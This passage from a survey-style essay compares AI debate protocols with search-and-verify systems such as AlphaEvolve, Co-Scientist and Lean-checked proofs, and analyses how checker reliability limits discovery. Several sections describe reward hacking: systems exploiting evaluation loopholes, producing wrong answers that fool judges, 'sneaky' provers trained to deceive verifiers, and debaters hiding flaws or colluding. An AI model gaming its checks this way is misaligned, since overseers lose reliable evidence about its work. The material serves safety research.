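Vojtech Kovařík, co-author of the mathematical model of debate with a fixed set of answers, argued that even a small shared penalty could cause problems. In his example, which Abram Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise his chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

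Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of winning if he says nothing. If he mentions the flaw, the judge follows the argument 90% of the time, and when the judge does, Bob wins 55% of the time. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Bob's choice | Wins | Loses | Judge confused | Average score if confusion is a draw | Average score if confusion means both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
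| Mention the flaw | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% | +0.09 | −0.01 |

Here, a penalty for confusing the judge gives Bob a reason to hide a fatal flaw, even though it seems like a sensible way to encourage clear arguments. Kovařík expected the same problem with almost any departure from fully opposed rewards. Whenever the total reward can change, the debaters may have to choose between exposing a flaw and keeping that total high.

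### Demski's scoring rule

Demski reached the opposite conclusion. He worried that a debater who had lost the argument would keep making misleading replies in the hope of having the last word. In his version of debate, the judge scores each statement as it comes. A debater earns 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, and the debater who made that argument loses 2 points. An unconvincing reply or a concession earns nothing. The debate can end at random after any turn.

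In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then replies that a friend could take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, and the second system concedes, so both finish with −1.

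The larger penalty is meant to encourage concession. Let r be the chance that the other debater convincingly rebuts a reply. If the penalty for being rebutted were only 1 point, a convincing reply would be worth 1 − r on average. This is never negative, so a losing debater might as well try another lie. With a penalty of 2, the reply is worth 1 − 2r, so conceding is better whenever r is above one half.

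| Chance of a convincing rebuttal | Average value with a 1-point penalty | Average value with a 2-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 60% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.8 |

Demski saw two further advantages. The score for a statement depends only on that statement and the next one, so training could encourage debaters to answer the current point honestly rather than plan many moves ahead. The rule also allows both debaters to be honest, so developers could penalise any sign of lying inside the neural network. He thought such a penalty might disrupt ordinary debate, where he expected one side to have to lie. The second advantage is doubtful because Irving and colleagues let both debaters defend the same answer, so neither has to lie in their version either.

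Rohin Shah objected that the rule could also discourage an honest debater from speaking. Suppose the first debater lies and the second knows an honest rebuttal. If the first has a 60% chance of finding a misleading but convincing answer to that rebuttal, the second loses 0.2 points on average by speaking, so it will concede and leave the lie unchallenged. With a 1-point penalty, it would gain 0.4 points on average and speak up. Demski had recognised a similar danger. Because every successful rebuttal lowers the debaters' combined score by a point, that score is highest when neither objects to anything.

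Shah argued that in the worst case, every argument, honest or not, has a convincing rebuttal. The debaters' rewards then do not distinguish honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy. If debaters eventually run out of misleading replies, honesty can win a long enough debate under ordinary zero-sum scoring.

Demski accepted much of this and added a note to his essay conceding that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. He still hoped that misleading rebuttals would be harder to find during training than honest ones, even if a clever enough debater could always find a misleading one. This is close to the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it gives developers little reason to give up zero-sum rewards.

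Scoring each statement separately could still help with discovery, although Demski doesn't discuss this. In the holiday question, the 2018 rules make Alice lose if she replaces Alaska with Hawaii halfway through. Under Demski's rule, she would lose 2 points when Bali defeated Alaska but could earn 1 back if Hawaii convincingly defeated Bali, so she would have a reason to mention a better answer as soon as she thought of it. She would still finish with −1, so training would favour opening with Hawaii next time.

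## AI systems that find new solutions, and how their results are checked

Under the 2018 rules, a debater can't improve its answer once the debate has started. By contrast, most of the AI systems known for finding new results improve an answer repeatedly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best documented, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by rewriting computer programs.

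### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can score any proposed solution. One is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions the record was 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Such an arrangement is very hard to find, but a computer can easily check it by confirming that each sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap.

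The search is a loop.

1. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which runs a program and gives it one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs, their scores and any advice from the user into a prompt.
4. A language model suggests changes to the chosen program.
5. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
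6. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

Two versions of Gemini make the suggestions, a faster one that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally supplies better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, because a program that looks mediocre now may lead to solutions that the current best one can't.

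For many mathematical problems, the program being evolved is a search method. It starts from the best arrangement found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a quick search through millions of arrangements.

The language models propose candidate programs, and the user's evaluation function can reject them. Programs compete for a place in later prompts, but neither the models nor the evaluation function benefits when another part fails.

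FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used the same idea on a smaller scale. It evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Because larger matrices can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 grids of smaller ones, the reduction compounds. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which can be split five times, using the new method at every level takes about 10% fewer multiplications than using Strassen's.

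Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

They then tested whether the models would have done as well without the loop, by making many separate attempts. In one comparison, they gave the models the same starting program every time, so no suggestion could build on an earlier one. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

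Selection makes a very rare answer reachable, but only if the intermediate steps score better than what came before. The matrix result took 15 successive mutations. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of suggesting each of 15 necessary changes. The chance of suggesting all of them at once is one in 10¹⁵. If each change raises the score by itself and the system keeps it, the model needs only 150 attempts on average.

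### What the score has to do

Novikov and colleagues restrict AlphaEvolve to problems whose solutions a machine can grade. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 such problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

Even here, AlphaEvolve could exploit loopholes in the evaluation instead of solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues describe as a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the evaluation checks only a finite number of points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass. A long enough search for high scores will tend to find such gaps, even when no one is trying to persuade the checker.

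In some cases, scores also worked better when they gave credit for near misses. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. Counting only the pairs that touch gives no credit for a pair that almost touches. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

Another experiment is directly relevant to debaters that settle for Bali because neither has thought of Hawaii. AlphaEvolve had to find a small set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q³ᐟ² was possible, without saying how. It immediately began to find much smaller sets, and eventually left out about that many points. For q around 10,000, that means leaving out roughly a million points instead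 of 90,000, ignoring constant factors. Evidence that a better answer exists can therefore help a system find it, even when the evidence contains no part of the answer. In this case, though, the evidence came from mathematicians who had already solved the problem.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with the system, reports that they spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's loop doesn't do this work, which is a large part of discovery.

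Using a variety of models also helped. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one, perhaps because the weaker model produced different approaches.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding solutions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They don't think it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

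### Ranking hypotheses by debate

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a language model to judge hypotheses that no program can score, such as which drug might treat leukaemia. In Co-Scientist, separate agents, all running on Gemini, propose, review, rank and refine hypotheses. A scientist sets the goal and can add ideas or criticism as the system works.

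The ranking comes from a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and a simulated scientific debate helps decide which is better. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The winner takes points from the loser, which makes the tournament zero-sum between hypotheses. But the ratings are not a training reward, so no agent learns to win debates. They help the system choose and improve hypotheses.

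Gottweis and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributes. A debate prompt significantly improved the ranking agent's ordering of the hypotheses and made the agent less likely to favour one because of its position in the prompt. This is rare evidence about debate inside a system built for discovery, but the benefit is for verification, since the hypotheses already existed when the ranking agent compared them. Two other parts did more to shape the hypotheses. The refining agent substantially improved their quality, and giving the reviewing agent a search engine kept out ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

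Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as Co-Scientist spent more time on them. This is weaker evidence than a rising score in AlphaEvolve, because the ratings reflect Gemini's preferences. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that such a tournament can favour ideas that persuade the judge over ideas that are true. In a separate blind test on 11 biomedical problems, human experts also preferred Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of other AI systems. But they rated how novel and important the ideas seemed, and couldn't tell which would prove correct.

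Only laboratory work could settle that, and Gottweis and colleagues describe three cases.

- **Leukaemia.** The system suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, for acute myeloid leukaemia. Several killed cancer cells in laboratory dishes at doses that patients could receive.
- **Liver scarring.** It suggested new targets for treatment. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026), which covered the paper's publication in *Nature* in May 2026, one resulting candidate was the cancer drug vorinostat. In small liver tissues grown in a laboratory, it reduced a change linked to scarring by 91%.
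- **Antibiotic resistance.** Researchers asked how a certain piece of DNA manages to spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed that it uses the tails of different viruses, which the researchers had already found but not yet published.

The third case is a good test of whether the system could produce a correct hypothesis that it hadn't read, but the answer was new only to the system. The results in the first two cases were new to everyone, but they come from lab experiments on cells and tissues, and a treatment that works there may still fail in patients. Experts took part in all three cases, and in the leukaemia work they chose which of many predictions to test. The successes therefore show that the system's list contained good ideas, but not how often the ideas the tournament ranks highest are right.

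This difference in checking limits how far the search can go. Novikov and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve can run for many steps because its evaluation function discards the language model's mistakes as they occur. Co-Scientist has to rely on the model's own judgments for many rounds before a laboratory tests anything. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a candidate in mathematics or program search often costs almost nothing to check, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

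### Checking proofs with a model or a mathematician

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, but most proofs are written in ordinary language, which a simple program can't check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to write and check proofs. A version trained as a checker looks for faults in proofs, and its scores help train the proof writer. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to check, so the developers use more computing power to check the difficult ones, then train a better checker on the results.

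This looks like a debate in which Alice writes a solution and Bob attacks it, except that Bob earns more when Alice loses, which gives him a reason to invent faults. The DeepSeek checker is trained to be accurate, so it has no such incentive. It invented faults anyway, perhaps because a checker can correctly give a bad proof a low mark while citing a mistake that isn't there. The developers added a second check on whether the reported faults were real, which removed most of the problem. They also rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing faults in its own work before submitting it, so criticism helps improve the answer as well as reject it.

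The model did well on competition problems, which people had already solved. Its developers present research mathematics as a hope for later.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench in which mathematicians direct AI agents that suggest ideas, search the literature, run calculations and try to prove theorems. The mathematicians and agents work toward the same result. In early tests, the workbench helped researchers solve open problems and find papers they had overlooked. It also scored 48%, the highest at the time, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult problems with known answers. The benchmark measures how well the agents search for solutions. The open problems are better evidence of discovery, but the mathematicians deserve part of the credit for solving them.

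### Exact checking of open problems

A mathematician can also write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test that used Lean. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

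GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more. The table covers all the attempts on the five problems Astra solved.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
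| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts on the other problems and solved none. With even a 2% chance of success on each attempt, it would have failed all 172 only about 3% of the time. Bad luck therefore doesn't explain the failures on most of the list. Extra attempts helped with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, much as in the dispute over pass@k, and made no difference to the rest.

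A different model could solve some of those. Epoch AI later counted solutions to 17 of the 68 as of 29 October 2026, many from a single OpenAI release that month.

In these runs, one model proposed proofs without an opponent, and a program called Comparator rejected the bad ones. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and uses only permitted assumptions, because a model pushed to succeed might otherwise prove something easier. People still had to check that each Lean statement matched the problem Erdős had in mind.

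Exact checking can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. In some of the failures in Epoch AI's test, the model may have been able to find a proof but not to translate it within the budget.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

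On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

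If the claims hold up, no earlier system came close to discovery on this scale. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that those without a Lean proof of their main result may contain mistakes.

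OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error was in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

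Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it is weak evidence about the error rate because few people had read the papers by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The papers may be slow to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Readers have to find any doubtful steps themselves, whereas in a debate an opponent would point them out to the judge.

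Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI published about one group of results for every 11 problems posed, but this isn't a success rate, because it left out results it considered minor and one group may cover several problems. Some mathematicians suspect the model thought of certain questions itself, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. That would be closer to invention than solving a problem from a list, but OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about it.

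A Lean proof can't show that a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Bloom corrected him. The model had found correct solutions in existing papers, and the problems were "open" only in the sense that Bloom hadn't known about those papers.

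### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. The researchers gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work, since they knew the subject and had their own answers.

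The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question. This may be because engineering gives constant feedback, since a program either runs or it doesn't, whereas an agent doing research gets no sign on the second day that its approach won't answer the question. But two papers are a small sample, and the agents may have just lacked good ideas. The authors graded the work at the end, when they could reject it but couldn't guide the search.

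### Selection without an opponent

The systems differ in who or what rejects a bad answer, but none rewards one AI system for another's failure the way debate does.

| System | What proposes answers | What rejects them | Does one part gain when another fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Language models that modify earlier programs | The user's evaluation function | No, although programs compete for places in prompts |
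| Co-Scientist | Agents that write and refine hypotheses | A tournament with simulated debates, then experts and laboratories | Hypotheses take rating points from each other, but the agents earn no reward |
| AI co-mathematician | Agents and mathematicians | Mainly the mathematicians | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A model trained to write proofs | A model trained to find faults accurately | No |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | One model | Lean and Comparator | No |
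| Agents on the NeurIPS questions | AI agents | The original papers' authors, at the end | No |

AlphaEvolve is the clearest evidence that selection can lead to discovery, provided the candidates vary and the score is reliable. It also supports the idea that pressure to beat the current best answer can produce a better one. But this is only indirect evidence about debate, because the pressure came from a fixed score and the system could keep and modify partial successes.

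Debate might be most useful where solutions can't be scored automatically. A system like AlphaEvolve could propose a change to a hypothesis or a plan, and a judge could use a debate to decide whether the new version was better than the old one. Co-Scientist already does something similar, but its debaters gain nothing by winning. Replacing them with opponents trained to win might expose more flaws, but the judge would have to be very reliable, because the more candidates a system tries, the more wrong ones a fallible judge will accept.

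## Matching the protocol to the task

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 candidate answers and only one is good. A checker accepts 95% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones. It will probably accept the good candidate, but it will also accept about 100 of the 9,999 bad ones, so under 1% of the candidates it accepts are good. If it accepted only one in a million bad candidates, about 99% of the candidates it accepted would be good.

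Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes this calculation as a multiplication:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of good candidates accepted / share of bad candidates accepted)

| Good candidates | Bad candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49% |

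Drawing more candidates of the same kind doesn't change these percentages. But people usually widen a search because the likely answers have failed, and good answers are scarcer among the unlikely ones. Each time good answers become ten times rarer, the checker has to accept bad candidates a tenth as often to stay as reliable.

Good results with two supplied answers therefore don't carry over to search. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges chose correctly 84% of the time. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of good candidates and 16% of bad ones. If half the candidates are good, 84% of those she accepts will be good. If one in 10,000 is good, only about one in 1,900 of those she accepts will be.

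Several checks in a row can make up for the weakness of each. If their errors are independent, the ratios in Aksu's formula multiply. Three checks that each accept 95% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones would raise the share of good ones from 0.9% to 99%, while losing about one good candidate in seven. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

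Medical research has had the same problem. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 links studied at least three times, only six were consistently replicated. Chance findings, small samples and the tendency to publish only positive results were among the causes. Moonesinghe and colleagues show that replication raises the share of findings that are true, much as a second independent check does.

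Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in programming. They had models write programs until one passed the standard tests for a task, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Some weak models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

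A long search also tends to mean the task is hard for the model. If the model needs 100 attempts to pass the tests, it probably writes correct programs very rarely, so the one that passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if they ignored the compute that the attempts used.

### Searching for what the judge will accept

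The 1% figure in the first example describes typical bad candidates. A system that searches for whatever the checker accepts won't keep producing typical ones. Suppose the checker's mistakes all involve answers with a confident opening line. If the system learns to write that kind of line every time, the checker will accept nearly all its bad answers, and the user will learn almost nothing from an acceptance. Aksu's formula assumes that among correct candidates, and among incorrect ones, the checker's errors don't depend on how the system produced the candidate, but search can break that assumption.

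Gupta and Joshi report several measurements of this effect. In one study, an attacker looked for software fixes that were wrong but passed the automatic tests. It found one for 18.4% of tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. In another, a checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how results change when a system searches through more answers for the one a learned judge scores highest. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the judge was a reward model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Results improved at first as the number of answers grew, then got worse.

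The researchers also tested a remedy they call caution. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When its prediction for an answer was far off, they treated that answer as unusual and lowered its score.

| Test | Judge alone, best result | Judge alone, 512 answers | Judge with caution, best result | Judge with caution, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
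| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the judge and choosing the most typical answer worked better than either method, so the judge's score hurt more than it helped. A stronger judge might stay reliable for longer. But a remedy that penalises unusual answers is a problem for discovery, since new ideas are likely to be unusual too.

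Testing a judge on a small search doesn't show how it will do on a large one. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that accuracy at high computing budgets cannot, in general, be predicted from results at low ones. The outcome of a small search depends on how the judge handles ordinary answers, while the outcome of a very large one depends on how it ranks the few answers with the highest scores, which a small test may never produce.

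*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate scores for each criterion all helped an AI judge choose better among candidates. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

That difference matters even more when the judge's verdicts train the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

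A similar trick that worked only half the time did no such damage, because correct answers earned more reward. This suggests that on easy tasks, an opponent in a debate doesn't have to expose every trick. But on a task where the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a trick that fools the judge once in 100 attempts earns about 100 times as much reward as trying to solve the problem, so the opponent would have to expose tricks far more reliably.

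### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

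The researchers then tried prover-verifier training, which repeats three steps.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for convincing but incorrect solutions.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

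Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people with limited time got better at judging its solutions, even though only a small model had checked them in training.

Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed with a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, perhaps because that verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, which would also be a concern in a debate where the judge is a copy of the debaters.

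The method reduces accuracy, an effect the researchers call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

Kim and Lee tried to remove this drawback by dividing the work between two models. One model, the solver, learns only to find correct answers. The other, the translator, keeps the solver's answer but rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky counterpart to the translator argues for wrong answers. To discourage the translator from making the solver's mistakes look convincing, they reward it for a persuasive rewrite only when the solver was right.

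| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator preserved almost all the solver's accuracy. The single prover may have been less accurate partly because it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

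This division is promising for discovery because the solver can search in whatever way works, even if its reasoning looks strange. But both methods use known answers during training, so developers would have to hope that the solver still writes checkable solutions when it works on an unsolved problem.

### Combining cooperation and opposition

Developers could also separate the people or systems that produce an answer from those that attack it. Several agents would share ideas and agree on one proposal, then a separate opponent would argue against it before a judge. In the holiday question, Alice and Bob could move from Alaska to Bali to Hawaii as they talked, and face an opponent only after settling on a proposal. The adversarial questioner that Irving and colleagues proposed for amplification similarly combines the two approaches.

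*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example of the checking stage. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing its calculation, and the reviewer challenges a step that uses a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

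The group could then repair the program and submit it again, which the 2018 rules don't allow. But each revision is another attempt to get past the same opponent, and after 20 rounds the group may have learned which faults that opponent overlooks. An opponent whose objections the group has never seen should therefore make the final check. The opponents also shouldn't benefit if the proposal succeeds, or they may collude with the group.

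In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski suggests another combination, in which the judge can start new debates on questions that would help settle the original one. While training a new generation of debaters, developers could use the previous generation for these smaller debates. The judge then gets some of the benefit of decomposition without answering the subquestions herself.

A judge with this power could ask, "Is there anywhere better than Bali?" Alice could then open the new debate with Hawaii, whereas she would lose the original debate for switching to it. A debater would still have to think of Hawaii, although experience with AlphaEvolve suggests that knowing a better answer exists can help.

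The smaller debates have their own errors. If a verdict depends on ten of them and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Demski says developers would need a further argument that such a system is safe.

### What the choice depends on

Once someone can list the options, the hard part of discovery is done. Debate suits a short list because each side can defend one option and look for evidence against the other. A longer list might need a tournament of debates.

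When good answers are rare and nobody can list them, developers should base the number of candidates they consider on how good the checker is. As a rough guide, the rate at which the checker accepts bad candidates has to be well below the share of candidates that are good. If developers can't get that rate low enough, they should consider fewer candidates or add a separate check.

An opponent can lower that rate only by showing the judge what is wrong. Demski explicitly states the assumption that every sufficiently bad proposal and every bad objection has a flaw someone could explain. Debate suits the software library example because the judge can settle the dispute by looking up a fact. But if a drug causes harm only after ten years of use, and nothing known today predicts that harm, no opponent can point it out in time.

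Decomposition suits problems whose parts don't depend too much on each other. If the parts interact, the agents need to see each other's work and revise their own.

Some answers also require agents to combine partial ideas. Win-or-lose rewards discourage this, because a debater who shares half of a good idea may help its opponent find the other half. If Alice knows a cheap way to build a bridge's foundations and Bob knows a better design for the span, each has a reason to keep quiet, and the judge may never see a design that uses both ideas. Cooperation avoids this problem if the agents really share a goal.

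How much that trust matters depends on the checker. An exact check rejects a false proof whether its author made a mistake or intended to deceive. But if the judge can be fooled, agents that share a reward might collude. When a task requires both combining ideas and protecting against deception, the most reasonable choice is to have agents cooperate on an answer and then have an independent opponent challenge it, though this conclusion rests on argument rather than experiments.

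### Four tasks

The table applies these conditions to four tasks. "E" marks entries that rest on experiments, and "A" marks those that rest on argument.

| | Choosing between two known treatments | Finding a proof | Designing a molecule | Setting a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the options? | Yes (A) | No (A) | Only some of them (A) | No (A) |
| Are good answers rare? | No (A) | Yes, for open problems (E) | Yes (A) | Probably (A) |
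| Can an opponent show a flaw briefly? | Often (A) | Usually, and Lean can reject a faulty proof without an opponent (E) | Sometimes, but many flaws appear only in a laboratory (A) | Seldom (A) |
| Does the problem divide? | Yes, into benefits, risks and costs (A) | Often, once someone finds the right intermediate results (A) | Partly, since improving one property can spoil another (A) | Poorly (A) |
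| Do agents need to merge ideas? | Rarely (A) | Sometimes (A) | Often (A) | Usually (A) |
| How much does trust in the agents matter? | Somewhat (A) | Little, if the check is exact (A) | Less once laboratory results arrive (A) | A great deal (A) |
| Suggested arrangement | Debate, with each side defending one treatment (A) | Repeated attempts, checked in Lean (E) | Cooperative search, then an opponent, then laboratory tests (A) | Cooperative drafting, debates on particular claims, and a human decision (A) |

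Each of the two treatments starts out about equally likely to be the better one, so a judge who is right 84% of the time is useful. A debater might point out that the main trial of one treatment excluded patients over 75, which matters if the patient is 80. But the experiments behind this recommendation used short stories and exam questions, where one answer was definitely correct. Two treatments may suit different patients, or neither may work, so the debaters should be free to argue for those conclusions too.

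Experimental support is strongest for finding proofs, but someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that found some statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove.

Search makes this worse because a model is more likely to prove the faulty statements that happen to be easy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally trivial, and a model proves all 10 of those but only 1% of the rest. It will produce about 20 valid proofs, and half of them will be proofs of the trivial statements. A person should therefore take particular care when reading the statements the model proves.

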